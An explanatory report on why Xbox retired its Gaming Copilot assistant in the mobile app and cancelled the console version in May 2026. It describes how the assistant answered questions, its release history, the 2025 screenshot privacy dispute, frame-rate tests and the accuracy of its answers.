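# Why Xbox retired its Copilot AI assistant on mobile and cancelled it on consoles

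## What Xbox announced in May 2026

Xbox is Microsoft's video game business. It makes the Xbox consoles, publishes games, and sells Game Pass, a subscription to a library of games. Many of its customers don't own a console and instead play on Windows PCs or handheld devices, or stream games to a phone or television.

Copilot is the brand Microsoft has used since 2023 for its AI assistants in Windows, Office and other products. The assistants run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce answers in ordinary language. The Xbox version is Gaming Copilot, which Microsoft announced in March 2025 as "Copilot for Gaming". Players could ask it for help with a game, suggestions for new games to play, or information about their own account.

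On Tuesday 5 May 2026, Xbox chief executive Asha Sharma announced on X that Xbox would wind down Copilot in its phone app and stop work on the version it had promised for consoles. She did not mention the two other versions, on Windows PCs and the ROG Xbox Ally handheld. Some of the coverage missed this, and a person who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that Microsoft was removing Copilot from every Xbox product, which Sharma had not announced.

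Sharma was president of CoreAI, Microsoft's engineering group for AI platforms and tools, before she took over Xbox, according to Engadget's *Xbox is ditching Microsoft's Copilot AI* (2026). She took over in February 2026, after Phil Spencer retired following 38 years at Microsoft. Tom's Hardware's *Xbox CEO Asha Sharma kills Copilot for Gaming* reports that she then cut Game Pass prices, changed the division's name from Microsoft Gaming back to Xbox, and ended "This is an Xbox", an advertising campaign that presented phones, laptops and televisions as Xboxes too. She also teased a new console, codenamed Project Helix. MobileSyrup (2026) reported that people were wary of what an AI executive would do to games. Sharma had tried to reassure them by promising to avoid "soulless AI slop", but MobileSyrup still called the Copilot decision a surprise.

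### The wording of the post

Most of the post was about changes Sharma had made to Xbox's senior management that day. She began by saying Xbox needed to move faster and get closer to players and developers. At the end, she wrote that players would see Xbox "begin to retire features that don't align with where we're headed". Xbox would "begin winding down" Copilot on phones and "stop development" of it on consoles.

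That is everything she wrote about Copilot. She used one verb for phones and another for consoles, and the two describe quite different events.

"Mobile" meant the Xbox mobile app, which players use to manage their Xbox account, games and friends. The announcement did not cover Microsoft's general Copilot app for phones, which Microsoft was still updating in June. Xbox had begun testing Gaming Copilot on mobile almost a year earlier, on 28 May 2025, in English, for adults in the United States and a few other countries (*Testing for Copilot for Gaming (Beta) Begins Rolling Out on Mobile Devices*, 2025). In September, Microsoft's *Gaming Copilot (Beta) coming to Windows PC* (2025) gave October as the release month for the ordinary app on Apple and Android phones, and by late November Xbox (2025) listed the assistant as available there. On 30 March 2026, five weeks before Sharma's post, Xbox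 was still inviting players on its website to tap the Gaming Copilot button whenever they were playing on a console or PC.

So winding down on mobile meant taking away something that people could already use. Sharma set no date for it, so someone who read the post on 5 May couldn't tell whether the assistant's button would still be there in June. The phrase "begin winding down" also left the method open. Xbox could have left the assistant running for a while without improving it, hidden the button from new users, deleted the button in an app update, or switched off the service behind it.

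Sharma also did not say what would happen to players' existing conversations with the assistant. Xbox's official FAQ, *Gaming Copilot (Beta)*, explained in December 2025 that phone users could delete their history in the app's settings or through Microsoft's online privacy dashboard. Those settings would presumably disappear with the assistant, leaving only the dashboard.

Xbox never released the console version. In September 2025, the company promised in *Your Personal Gaming Sidekick Awaits* to keep optimizing the assistant for consoles "in the near future". At the Game Developers Conference in March 2026, according to Engadget, Microsoft was still planning a console launch for later that year. Sharma was already in charge of Xbox by then, and she cancelled the console version within two months.

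The cancellation removed nothing from anyone's console, but console players are losing the phone version, which let them ask the assistant questions while they played on the television. With the console version cancelled and the phone version being retired, people who play only on a console will have no version of Gaming Copilot to use.

### Retired, cancelled or left in place

In this report, a company *retires* a version when it withdraws one the public could use, and *cancels* a version when it stops work before release. A company *leaves a version in place* when the public can use it and no change has been announced.

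| Version of Gaming Copilot | On 5 May 2026 | Sharma's announcement | Outcome | Known status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox mobile app | In use, as a beta | "Begin winding down" | Retired | No confirmed removal date |
| Xbox consoles | Never released | "Stop development" | Cancelled | No sign of a revival |
| Game Bar on Windows PCs | In use, as a beta | Not mentioned | Left in place | Unconfirmed |
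| ROG Xbox Ally | In use, as a beta | Not mentioned | Left in place | Unconfirmed |

"Retired" seems a fair word for the phone version of Gaming Copilot, even though Microsoft labelled the assistant a beta, meaning unfinished software on trial, everywhere it appeared. Xbox had opened it to adults everywhere except mainland China, and they did not have to be Xbox Insiders, the players who sign up to test unfinished features. Removing it therefore took away an app feature people could already use, whereas the console version was cancelled before release.

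The terms "mobile" and "console" probably don't cover the ROG Xbox Ally, a handheld Windows PC that ASUS makes under the Xbox name. Xbox's question-and-answer page listed the mobile app, Game Bar and the Ally as separate places where players could find the assistant, so "mobile" means the phone app. "Stop development", the phrase Xbox used for consoles, also fits the Ally badly, because its owners could already talk to the assistant by holding down the Library button. Since the Ally is a Windows PC, Xbox will most likely treat its version of Gaming Copilot the same way as the one in Game Bar, the panel that Windows can open over a running game.

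The conclusion that Copilot was left in place on PC and the Ally rests entirely on Sharma's silence about those versions, and she did not promise to keep them. Tom's Hardware pointed out at the time that she had not addressed them and called their future unclear. Neowin's *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot AI is being retired on Xbox* made the same point about Game Bar, and added that PC players could turn the assistant off in the panel's widget menu.

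### Reports that went too far

The full headline of Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026) overstates the phase-out by extending it to "the entire Xbox ecosystem". That ecosystem includes Game Bar and the Ally, and Sharma announced nothing about either.

The opening of heise online's *Xbox Copilot is being scrapped* also overstates the announcement, reporting that the Xbox Gaming Copilot "is being discontinued" without making an exception for Windows. The article then understates the change on phones, reporting only that Xbox will stop developing the assistant further. Sharma said Xbox would stop development on consoles and withdraw the assistant from phones.

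Engadget reported that Xbox would remove Copilot from the mobile app and from consoles, but Copilot was never on consoles. The line under Engadget's headline correctly said the assistant was "no longer coming to consoles". The error is small, but it presents a cancelled plan as a withdrawn product and makes the event look larger than it was.

TweakTown's *Microsoft scraps Copilot on Xbox consoles in new business reorientation* contains a different, more tempting mistake. According to the article, Microsoft will "apparently" keep the gaming assistant on Windows 11. This may well be right, but TweakTown cited no statement from Microsoft to support it. The short summary at the top of the article omits "apparently" and reads as though Sharma herself had mentioned keeping Copilot on Windows. On 5 May, she did not say whether the PC version would be kept or cancelled.

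The confusion is understandable. Sharma wrote "Copilot" without the word "Gaming", and to anyone who thinks of Xbox as a console with a companion app, mobile and console sound like all of it. Jacob Andreou, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, may have added to the confusion by reposting the announcement, thanking Sharma, and writing that it was critical to remove Copilot "from places where it doesn't live up to its promise". Andreou didn't name those places. Windows Latest, which reported that Andreou deleted the post shortly afterwards, took the deletion as a sign that Microsoft found the admission embarrassing. That is a plausible guess, but neither the post nor its deletion shows what Microsoft meant to do with Game Bar.

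### What happened to each version afterwards

TechRadar's *Microsoft has finally realized what most of us knew all along* (2026), published after the announcement, described the assistant as still available in the Xbox mobile app. No source confirms that Xbox has since removed the button from the app, or gives a date for its removal. Xbox seems to have published no support article about the withdrawal, and its official December 2025 page, which lists all three working versions, predates the announcement.

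The app's release dates don't show whether Xbox has removed the assistant from phones either. Xbox released a new version for Android in August 2026 and one for iPhones in November, and either could have dropped the button. But Gaming Copilot depended on an online service that combined a player's Xbox activity with Bing search results, so Microsoft could presumably have switched it off without updating the app. Seven months after Sharma's post, the assistant is probably no longer running on phones, but that is an inference from her promise, and nobody appears to have reported the removal.

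The decision is clearest for consoles. About a month after the post, Sharma discussed it in a Bloomberg interview. *It Was An Xbox Decision* (Parreno, 2026) quotes her as saying that she made the decision herself and that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, "was cool with that". She treated the matter as closed. The remarks Parreno quoted cover only consoles, not PCs or the Ally.

The evidence about Copilot on PCs consists mostly of omissions. On 11 May, six days after the announcement, Xbox Support published notes for an update to its Windows app, which a forum user reposted as *New Xbox app version 2605.1001.12.0 for Windows 11* (2026). The update fixed a bug that made Game Bar widgets open on their own. Gaming Copilot is a Game Bar widget, so Xbox was at least still maintaining the feature that Copilot runs in. The notes don't mention Copilot, which is consistent with Xbox either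 leaving the assistant alone or planning to remove it later.

In November Xbox began giving Insiders a rebuilt version of the same PC app. *Xbox PC App Receives Significant Upgrade Starting Today, Plus More Cloud Gaming* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a simpler library, better search, friends in the main menu, and a launch up to 60% faster in Xbox's internal tests. The article does not mention Gaming Copilot, but that is weak evidence of whether Xbox had kept the assistant. Although players needed the PC app installed to use it, the assistant was part of Game Bar, a separate piece of software, so an article about the app's changes would be unlikely to cover it.

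Two other changes at Microsoft make the PC version harder to trace. Windows Latest reported that in the spring the company removed the Copilot logo from Notepad, the Windows text editor, but kept the AI functions under the name "Writing Tools". So if the words "Gaming Copilot" disappeared from a menu, that would not prove that the assistant was gone. In August, Microsoft announced that it would merge its consumer Copilot with the one it sells to businesses and drop several features. It is not clear whether or how that affects the gaming version.

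It is also unclear whether Gaming Copilot will still respond when an Ally owner holds down the Library button in December 2026, as no available source confirms or denies it. Gilbert reported that the rebuilt PC app is coming to Windows handhelds too, with better controller support.

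## What Gaming Copilot did and how it produced an answer

Gaming Copilot was a game assistant, software outside a game that answers a player's questions about it. A player stuck on a boss (a powerful enemy that blocks the way forward) could ask how to beat it. Kotaku (2026) called it "essentially game help run by an LLM" (large language model). Game help was most of what it did, but it also recommended games and answered questions about accounts.

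### What counts as a game assistant

Some studios build hints into their own games. These hints are part of the game's program, so they can use the player's exact position, health and equipment, but they work only in that game. Gaming Copilot ran outside every game, so it could cover games whose makers had done nothing to support it, but it had to piece together the player's situation from other information. Microsoft stressed this wide coverage when it spoke to developers at GDC in March 2026. According to Kotaku, studios could try to customise Xbox's AI features for their games, but the features would be there either way.

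AI-driven characters are also part of the game. If a language model writes a shopkeeper's lines while the player talks to him, the shopkeeper is still a character in the story, and the writers may want him to be ignorant or to lie. A game assistant, however, is defective if it lies about where to find a sword.

Image upscaling and developers' tools don't meet the definition because they don't answer players' questions. Upscaling turns a lower-resolution picture into a sharper one so that a game can run faster. Developers' tools help studio staff write code or test levels, usually before anyone has bought the game.

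The automatic highlight reel is harder to classify, but it is not a game assistant, because the player asks nothing and gets a video instead of an answer. Xbox gave it to Insiders with a ROG Xbox Ally in March 2026. The software records moments it predicts the player will want to keep, such as the defeat of a hard boss. Like Gaming Copilot, it runs outside the game, uses AI and has to recognise what is going on in play, and Microsoft presented both in the same talk. The distinction matters because Sharma's announcement in May named only Copilot.

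Some similar products are harder to classify. Outlook Respawn's *Microsoft Expands Gaming Copilot AI to Xbox Consoles* (2026) compared Gaming Copilot with Google's Play Games Sidekick and with Sony's AI "ghost player", which, as far as is publicly known, exists only as a patent application. GamingBolt's *Gaming Copilot is Coming to Xbox Series X/S in 2026* (2026) describes the ghost as a character, trained on game footage, that helps the player during the game. It would demonstrate a solution inside the game, which makes it more like a built-in hint. Microsoft's Game Assist, a version of its Edge browser for people playing on Windows 11, lets players use the web as they play, but they still have to find the right page and read it.

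### From a question to an answer

Microsoft seems never to have published a technical description of Gaming Copilot, but its blog posts, a list of frequently asked questions and a statement to the press are enough to trace most of how the assistant handled a question. In an example Xbox gave in May 2025, a player in *South of Midnight*, an adventure game published by Xbox, is stuck on a boss called Rougarou and wants tips.

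Players could ask Gaming Copilot questions by voice or text. On a phone, they opened the Gaming Copilot tab in the Xbox app and typed, or tapped a microphone icon and spoke. On a PC, they pressed Windows+G to open Game Bar, then opened the assistant's widget. Because opening a panel during a boss fight is awkward, Xbox added a push-to-talk shortcut in September 2025. The player pressed a chosen key combination, waited for a sound or a microphone icon, and asked. Xbox said the session would end automatically after the reply unless the player kept talking. For longer conversations, the player could pin the widget to the screen and shrink it, which Xbox called Mini Mode.

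Next the system has to identify the game, since "this boss" could mean any of thousands. Xbox promised that Gaming Copilot could do this but didn't explain how. The obvious way is through the player's account, because Xbox already keeps a history of what each person plays. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation on PCs, because Xbox Wire's *Gaming Copilot (Beta) Begins Rolling Out to Xbox Insiders on Game Bar* (2025) invited people to use the assistant by voice with "any game on PC". Some of those games come from other companies' shops and presumably send Xbox no record of play. Game Bar runs on the same computer as the game, so it could check which program is open, but this is a guess.

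On a PC, the system might then take a screenshot. Xbox introduced this in August 2025 for questions asked in Voice Mode, so that players could ask about things on the screen without describing them. For example, a player who didn't know the name Rougarou could ask how to beat the creature in front of them. Players could change the screenshot settings under "Capture Settings" in the widget. Xbox documented the feature only for spoken questions, so it is unclear whether typed questions could also trigger a screenshot.

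It is also unclear how often Gaming Copilot took screenshots. During a privacy dispute after the PC release, Microsoft gave Tom's Hardware a statement, reported in *Microsoft responds to Gaming Copilot controversy*. According to the part quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft denies accusations of screenshotting your gameplay to train Gaming Copilot*, the assistant had access to gameplay only when a person was playing and "actively using it". A player who kept the widget pinned for a long voice conversation might meet that condition all evening. Microsoft's posts also don't specify whether the PC or a Microsoft server interpreted the screenshots, and heise online's *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot takes screenshots* called the company's answers "not entirely clear". Under the privacy FAQ for its general Copilot, Microsoft processes images from a similar feature, Copilot Vision, only to respond to the user's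 request. It would be reasonable to expect the same of Gaming Copilot, but the FAQ covers a different product.

The system then gathers material for an answer. Xbox documented this step best, naming the player's Xbox activity and Bing as the two sources. For the Rougarou question, the activity might show how far the player had got in *South of Midnight*, based on achievements, the awards Xbox gives for completing set tasks in a game. It couldn't show how to win the fight. That advice would almost certainly come from the web, and Kotaku pointed out that it exists there because somebody wrote it, often to earn money from advertising. For a question about a Game Pass renewal date, the system would have to rely on the player's Xbox activity because a web search is useless.

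Xbox did not explain how the system turned a spoken question into a search, how many pages it used, or how it chose between guides that disagreed. It promised links when a reply included web sources, which implies that some replies had no web sources. Those replies must have relied on account data, the screenshot, or whatever the language model had learned in training.

Finally, the language model writes the reply. Judging by how such assistants usually work, it would draw on the question, the name of the game, the relevant account data, the search results and perhaps the screenshot. The player then reads the answer or hears it in a synthetic voice. Microsoft seems not to have named the model it used. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft reveals that GPT-4o will soon be available in Copilot* (2024) identified OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model used in a 2024 Minecraft demonstration. But that demonstration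 showed the general Copilot, a year before anyone could try the gaming version, and Microsoft could easily have changed models in between.

PC Gamer's *Microsoft's new Gaming Copilot AI tool promises to be your personal gaming* suggested that the tool added little to an ordinary web search, comparing its work to a Google search with a risk of invented answers. This seems about right for the Rougarou question, since a player who has the boss's name can type it into a search engine and find the same guides. Gaming Copilot had more to offer players whose hands were on a controller or who couldn't name what they were looking at, although PC Gamer noted that games usually display the names of the characters a player is talking to.

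### What each version had to go on

Xbox presented the phone as a useful "second screen" because it kept the conversation off the television and out of the way of the game. Thurrott's *Xbox's Copilot for Gaming Launches on iOS and Android in Beta* doubted that players would put down a controller to ask an AI a question on their phone, and suggested that the assistant belonged on the console.

The phone version could use the player's account and the web but, as far as Xbox's documentation shows, could not see the game. In November 2025 Xbox nevertheless advertised that Gaming Copilot on mobile "knows what's happening in your game in real-time". The claim most likely refers to account data, such as which game is running and which achievements the player has just unlocked, because Xbox described no way for the phone app to receive a picture from a television. Achievement data could show that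 a player beat the previous boss a minute ago, but the player would have to explain that they were now fighting Rougarou with almost no health left.

The Game Bar version could use screenshots, which gave it more information about the player's situation than the other released versions had. But boss fights often depend on timing, and a single image can show where the player is standing without showing that they dodge half a second late. Xbox's descriptions of the PC version also used the phrase "real-time", but the method it documented was screenshots, and it never said that the assistant watched continuous video.

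The assistant began on handhelds as a reduced version of the one on PCs. In August 2025, Xbox Wire described its handheld functions as limited and promised improvements before the ROG Xbox Ally went on sale on 16 October. By December, Ally owners had a dedicated push-to-talk button, which other Windows handhelds still lacked. The Ally runs Windows and Game Bar, so its assistant could probably use screenshots too.

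Much less is known about the console version. Microsoft showed a short video at GDC, and Pure Xbox's *Xbox 'Copilot' Demonstration Hints At How It'll Work On Your Series X|S* (2026) treated it as a hint of what console players would get. In the clips, as Kotaku described them, a man's voice explains how to tune a Ford Escort in a *Forza Horizon* racing game, how to get started in the pirate game *Sea of Thieves*, and where to find an item for a quest in *Diablo IV*. A web guide could answer all of these questions once the system had the name of the game and the car or quest, so the clips don't show whether the assistant would have been able to see the screen. That was probably possible, since consoles can already take screenshots. GamingBolt wrote the day after the talk that it was unknown whether the console launch would bring any new functions.

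The most certain benefit of the console version would have been convenience, since players could have asked for help without reaching for a phone. Thurrott had complained about having to do that with the mobile version.

### Release history

Xbox let people try the assistant in stages, and adults were the only ones who could use it at any of them.

| Date | Step | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
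| 20 May 2024 | Microsoft demonstrates its general Copilot in Minecraft | Nobody |
| 13 March 2025 | Xbox announces Copilot for Gaming on its podcast | Nobody yet |
| 28 May 2025 | Test in the beta version of the Xbox mobile app | Adults in more than 50 regions, in English |
| 6 August 2025 | Test in Game Bar on Windows PCs | Adult Xbox Insiders in selected regions, in English |
| 18 September 2025 | Wider release in Game Bar begins, spread over several weeks | Adults everywhere except mainland China |
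| 25 November 2025 | Xbox announces release in the ordinary mobile app | Adults everywhere except mainland China |
| 12 March 2026 | Xbox promises a console version at GDC | Nobody |

Microsoft showed the 2024 demonstration at a closed event for its new PCs. iPhone in Canada's *Microsoft's First Major Step into Integrating Copilot into Xbox* (2024) reported that it was a prerecorded 45-second video in which a "novice" player asked Copilot how to craft a sword. Press accounts differ on where the software was supposed to run. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI will be inside Minecraft, and other Xbox, PC games* (2024) reported that Microsoft would embed Copilot directly in games, where it would search the player's chests and inventory. In the clip described in Video Games Chronicle's *Microsoft shows how its Copilot AI will be able to give game*, however, Copilot asks the player to open the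 inventory and then lists what is missing. Software inside Minecraft would not have needed to ask, so Video Games Chronicle's account is more convincing. It also matches the design Microsoft later released on PCs, an assistant that runs outside the game and relies on pictures of it.

In another clip Copilot recognised zombies chasing the player and gave advice on how to escape. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, shared the videos and promised that Copilot would soon "see, hear, speak and help in real time". He was referring to Copilot in general, and Xbox announced its own assistant ten months later.

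*New Copilot for Gaming Aims to Save You Time* (Rubenstein, 2025) is Xbox's write-up of the announcement. Fatima Kardar, the Xbox vice president in charge of gaming AI, introduced the assistant on the company's podcast and argued that games are the only form of entertainment in which people get stuck. Xbox showed videos of the assistant giving advice during play and labelled them "product concepts only".

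The mobile test followed in May. Xbox named only a few of the countries, but Digital Watch's *Xbox app introduces Microsoft's AI Copilot in beta* put the total at more than 50 regions. Joining was harder for iPhone owners than for Android owners because Apple limits how many people can test an unfinished app. Thurrott reported that Xbox's places were already full on the day the test began.

Xbox then expanded access on PCs from an Insider test to a release in nearly every country within six weeks. The phone release took longer and did not arrive in October as promised. The age limit is a little odd because it excluded the many children who play Minecraft, the game in which Microsoft first demonstrated the assistant.

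By March 2026, consoles were the obvious next platform for Gaming Copilot. *Gaming AI at Xbox* (2026), GDC's listing for a talk on the assistant, names the speakers as Sonali Yadav, who managed Xbox's gaming AI products, and Haiyan Zhang, a Microsoft general manager. They were to cover what had worked in Gaming Copilot and what hadn't. The organisers did not plan to record the session, so the details come mostly from reporters. GamingBolt quoted Yadav as saying that "later this year, we will bring Gaming Copilot to the current-generation consoles". She said Xbox would then add the assistant to more services. Her timeline was firmer than the "near future" Xbox had given in September because it specified the year, though not the month.

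### What Xbox promised and what it delivered

By the time of Sharma's post, Xbox had delivered the main features it had announced in 2025. Players could ask for help with a game, and on PCs the assistant could see what was on their screen. They could also ask for recommendations based on their play history. Push-to-talk and better screen recognition had arrived by September 2025, and Xbox Wire's *Xbox September Update* credited early player feedback for both.

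| Promise | When Xbox made it | What Xbox had documented by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Game recommendations | March 2025 | Delivered in the May 2025 test |
| Help during play | March 2025 | Delivered in May 2025, with screenshots on PCs from August |
| Reminders of where a player left off | March 2025 | Answers about play history, but no separate reminder feature |
| Less time spent on downloads and updates | March 2025 | No such feature |
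| Closer contact with friends | March 2025 | No such feature |
| Proactive coaching | May 2025 | Still a future feature in Xbox's own posts |
| A console version | September 2025, then March 2026 | Never released |

The assistant Xbox delivered mostly answered questions. The promised help with downloads and updates would have required it to act on the player's behalf, and Xbox's release posts contain no sign that it ever could. Kardar had presented saving time on such chores as one of the product's main purposes.

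The reminders are harder to judge. TweakTown's *Xbox says its Gaming Copilot AI companion is being added to Xbox* (2026) credited the assistant with "session recaps", which would tell returning players what they were doing when they last played. Xbox's release posts list no such feature, and TweakTown may have been describing the original promise. But in September 2025, Xbox suggested that players ask about a character they had forgotten, including when they first met them. The assistant could answer from a published guide if the game introduces its characters in a fixed order, but if players can meet them in any order, a correct answer needs a record of that person's play. Xbox never explained where such a record would come from.

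One of the prototypes from March 2025 raises the same difficulty. CGMagazine's *AI in Gaming?* (2025) describes a scene from *Overwatch 2*, a team shooter in which each player picks a hero. A teammate had already taken Echo, the player's favourite, so Copilot recommended Cassidy, saying the player had done well with him on that map before. A screenshot might show which heroes were taken, but Copilot's reason depends on a record of the player's results with each hero on each map. Xbox described the released assistant as using play history and achievements, which are much less detailed. Microsoft owns the company that makes *Overwatch 2*, so it might have been able to arrange access to such records, but there is no evidence that it did.

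Proactive coaching is the most disputed feature because Microsoft contradicted itself about it. On 6 August 2025, Microsoft's *Gaming Copilot (Beta) available on Game Bar for Windows PC* (2025) listed it among the new PC version's features, while Xbox Wire listed it among those still to come. Xbox Wire is the better source because its post was detailed, whereas the Windows post was a short notice that referred readers to Xbox Wire for details. Six weeks later, Xbox was still promising "deeper insights and coaching to come". The December product page advertised "personalized coaching", but described it as tips and strategies for players who wanted them, which is ordinary question-answering.

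Proactive coaching would also have been a different product, because a coach that speaks up unasked has to follow the game the whole time to notice when the player needs help. Kardar had said in March that the assistant must not be intrusive and that players would decide when to use it. Microsoft later defended the PC version by saying that it had access to gameplay only while someone was actively using it. Xbox probably could not have kept both assurances and delivered the coaching unless players had explicitly agreed to let the assistant watch them play.

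## Objections over privacy, performance, accuracy and guide writers

Privacy was the most prominent complaint about Gaming Copilot. Microsoft gave its assurance about active use in October 2025, after a forum user accused the assistant of spying on players. Reviewers also found that it could slow games down and give wrong answers, and guide writers worried that it would rely on their work while taking away their readers.

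### The October 2025 privacy dispute

On 22 October 2025, a user called RedbullCola posted on the gaming forum ResetEra that Gaming Copilot had installed itself on their PC. Tom's Guide's *Gaming Copilot AI under fire* quotes the post. After watching the PC's network traffic, RedbullCola believed the assistant was sending Microsoft "everything I was doing". According to Tom's Hardware, this included a game they were playing under a non-disclosure agreement. They also found a setting called "Model training on text" switched on. They concluded that the software was taking screenshots of everything and extracting the text, and that Microsoft was training AI models on that text.

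RedbullCola reported seeing only network traffic and a switch, and the rest was interpretation. heise online noted that the post gave no details of the traffic. Programs like this normally encrypt what they send, so someone watching the connection can see where the data is going and how much there is, but usually can't tell whether it contains a screenshot. Other forum members disputed the accusation, and the administrators eventually locked the thread, according to TechRadar's *PC gamers claim Windows 11's Gaming Copilot is capturing gameplay*.

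The accusation combines three separate acts: capturing the screen, sending the picture to a server, and keeping it to train a model. Software can capture the screen and keep the picture on the PC. It can also send the picture to a server that uses it to answer a question and then deletes it.

| Act | RedbullCola's accusation | Microsoft's reply | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the screen | Constant and automatic | Only while a person is playing and actively using the assistant | How often, during a long conversation |
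| Sending it to a server | Automatic | No answer | Whether screenshots leave the PC |
| Training a model on it | Yes, on text from the screen | Not on screenshots, but possibly on text and voice conversations | Why the default settings differed between PCs |

Microsoft told Tom's Hardware that it did not train AI models on the screenshots, but that it might train them on players' text or voice conversations with the assistant. It also said in its FAQ, as quoted by TechRadar, that it did not store the screenshots.

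This makes RedbullCola's reading of the "text" setting doubtful. Carcasole reports in *Microsoft Is Training Its Gaming Copilot AI By Watching You Play Games* that the privacy menu has a separate switch for training on spoken conversations, so "text" most likely meant whatever a player typed to the assistant, not words on the screen. But the label was bad, and Tom's Hardware complained that nothing in the menu explained it. Microsoft's assurance also has a gap. If a player asks about a secret game and the assistant's reply describes the screen, that description is part of the conversation, and Microsoft had not ruled out training on it.

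Journalists who checked the default settings got different results. Carcasole found text training enabled and voice training disabled on a laptop. TweakTown's *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot watches you game and captures that data* also reports that text training was enabled, as was an option called "Personalization and memory". But Neowin checked several machines and found training disabled on all of them. Nobody has explained the difference. Microsoft may have varied the default by country, or the assistant may have copied a choice the user had already made for the general Copilot.

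A default of "on" would have been less surprising, given Microsoft's policies for Copilot in general. Microsoft announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) that it would start training on consumer data from Copilot. According to its privacy FAQ for the general assistant, users can opt out of training on their conversations, which are stored for 18 months by default. heise online pointed out that defaults matter especially in the European Union because of its data protection law, the GDPR.

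Microsoft did not tell Tom's Hardware whether screenshots left the PC, and the site sent follow-up questions. A staff member there could open the assistant on an old gaming PC without a neural processing unit, a chip built for running AI. heise online reasoned that either the PC's ordinary processors or Microsoft's servers must be running the AI.

Gaming Copilot more likely ran on Microsoft's servers than on the player's device. Windows Central's *5 key takeaways after testing AI gaming assistants* compared it with Project G-Assist, Nvidia's rival assistant, which runs on the player's own graphics card. Asking G-Assist a question sharply increased the card's workload, whereas Gaming Copilot processed questions in the cloud. daily.dev's *Microsoft builds on Recall with Gaming Copilot*, a short summary of a post by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, also reports that the assistant sent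 data to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and produced network traffic even when its panel was closed. The summary deserves less weight because it also claims that the assistant had no privacy settings, although several journalists had found them.

A player who asked for help on a PC was probably sending Microsoft a picture of the game. Someone playing a secret game had good reason not to ask, even if Microsoft deleted every picture immediately. But there is no good public evidence for the more alarming claim that the assistant, without being asked, sent pictures of everything a player did.

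Much of the coverage blurred the differences between capturing screenshots, sending them to Microsoft and using them for training. Carcasole's article opened by treating all three as a single established fact. Tom's Guide made the opposite mistake, reporting that Microsoft had denied sending screenshots or data when its statement did not deny this. By May 2026, Tom's Hardware was summarising the episode as a user's discovery that the assistant sent screen activity to Microsoft by default, although its original report had left open whether it did.

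Microsoft also called the assistant optional, which annoyed people because the company had installed it on their PCs without asking. It was optional in the sense that, by Microsoft's account, it could see a game only once the player used it. Players could hide the widget, but to uninstall it they had to remove all of Game Bar with PowerShell, a Windows command tool, and lose features that Neowin considered useful.

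The argument about screenshots concerned PCs and probably the ROG Xbox Ally. It didn't apply to the phone version, which had no documented way to see the game, although training on conversations could affect phone users too. Sharma withdrew the phone version, which had little to do with the dispute, and did not mention the PC version that had caused it.

Xbox may since have renamed that version. An undated Xbox page, *Get to the fun, faster*, appears to be later than the December 2025 one. It describes what is clearly the same product on PCs and the Ally, in mostly the same words, but calls it "game assist". (Microsoft's Edge browser for players has almost the same name.) The small print still lists phones, so the page is poor evidence of what Xbox has removed. But it suggests that Xbox kept the assistant on PCs for some time under a plainer name. If so, the privacy questions still apply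 there.

### Did it slow games down?

The only published measurement of Gaming Copilot's effect on frame rate, the number of pictures a game draws each second, seems to be in TechRadar's article on the privacy dispute. Isaiah Williams, a staff writer, played the demo of *Dead As Disco* in its "Infinite Disco" mode. With the assistant's model training settings on, the game mostly ran at 80 to 85 frames per second and often dipped into the 70s. With them off, it ran at 84 to 89, occasionally reached 90 or more, and never dipped into the high 70s.

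The midpoint of the frame rate range fell from 86.5 to 82.5 frames per second, a little under 5%, so each frame took about half a millisecond longer to draw. Few people would notice that difference, though they might notice the dips.

The cause of the difference is unclear because Williams changed the training settings, not the assistant itself. If Microsoft's account is right, those settings determine what the company may later do with a player's conversations. That work would happen on Microsoft's computers, so it should have no obvious effect on a game's speed. The settings may also have controlled something on the PC that Microsoft hadn't described. Or the two sessions may have differed, since frame rates change with what is on the screen. Williams did not name the PC's hardware or say how many times he repeated the test, so a difference between sessions remains a possible explanation.

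A day after the forum post, Notebookcheck's *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot AI not only raises privacy concerns* stated the result more firmly than Williams had. It presented Williams's ranges as average frame rates and the training settings as "AI monitoring". It also reported that the assistant needed Microsoft's Edge browser running in the background, but Williams had written only that players needed Edge to view and export the captured data.

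Windows Central expected Gaming Copilot to have no effect on performance beyond its call to the cloud. This makes sense for the language model, which is by far the most demanding part of the system, but the PC still has to take the screenshots and display the widget. The article gives no frame rates for Gaming Copilot, and its test PC had an RTX 5070 Ti, a powerful graphics card that could hide a small extra load.

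TechRadar and Notebookcheck both predicted a larger effect on handhelds like the Ally, whose weaker processors leave less performance to spare. That is plausible, but neither tested it. If the loss were the same 5% on a handheld, a game running at 40 frames per second would drop to 38. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the assistant's effect on battery life either, though that would matter more to many handheld owners.

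Microsoft doesn't seem to have responded to Williams's test. In August 2025, PCGamesN's *Microsoft Gaming Copilot AI promises to be your sidekick* had credited the company with already addressing the performance worry, because Xbox had promised "further optimizations" for handhelds. But Xbox Wire made that promise in a sentence about the handheld version's limited functions, without mentioning frame rates or batteries, so it could just as easily have meant better controls.

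The performance objection hardly applies to the phone version, because a phone can't slow down a game running on a console or PC. The console version might have slowed games down, but Xbox cancelled it before anyone outside the company could measure its effect.

### Right and wrong answers

Two hands-on tests describe the assistant's answers in enough detail to judge them. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Thinks Gamers Don't Actually Want to Play Their Games* describes a test on the ROG Xbox Ally X, the more expensive of the two Ally models, and Windows Central tested the assistant on a desktop PC.

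| Tester | Question | Answer | How good it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | How to get Kudos, a resource in *Hades II* | Complete more runs of the game | True, but left out selling items to a trader |
| Gizmodo | How to swap or put away weapons in *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* | Use an "item wheel" on the bumper button | Wrong: the game uses the directional pad |
| Gizmodo | How to lean around corners in the same game | Nudge the thumbstick | Wrong: the player has to click |
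| Gizmodo | The best balance of frame rate and picture quality in the same game | Medium graphics, the "Turbo" power setting and 720p resolution | Poor, in the tester's view |
| Windows Central | How to beat Hecate, a boss in *Hades II* | Her moves and the best upgrades to use against her | Good |
| Windows Central | What hardware is in this PC | A guess from the games the tester had played, and ways to check | Little help |
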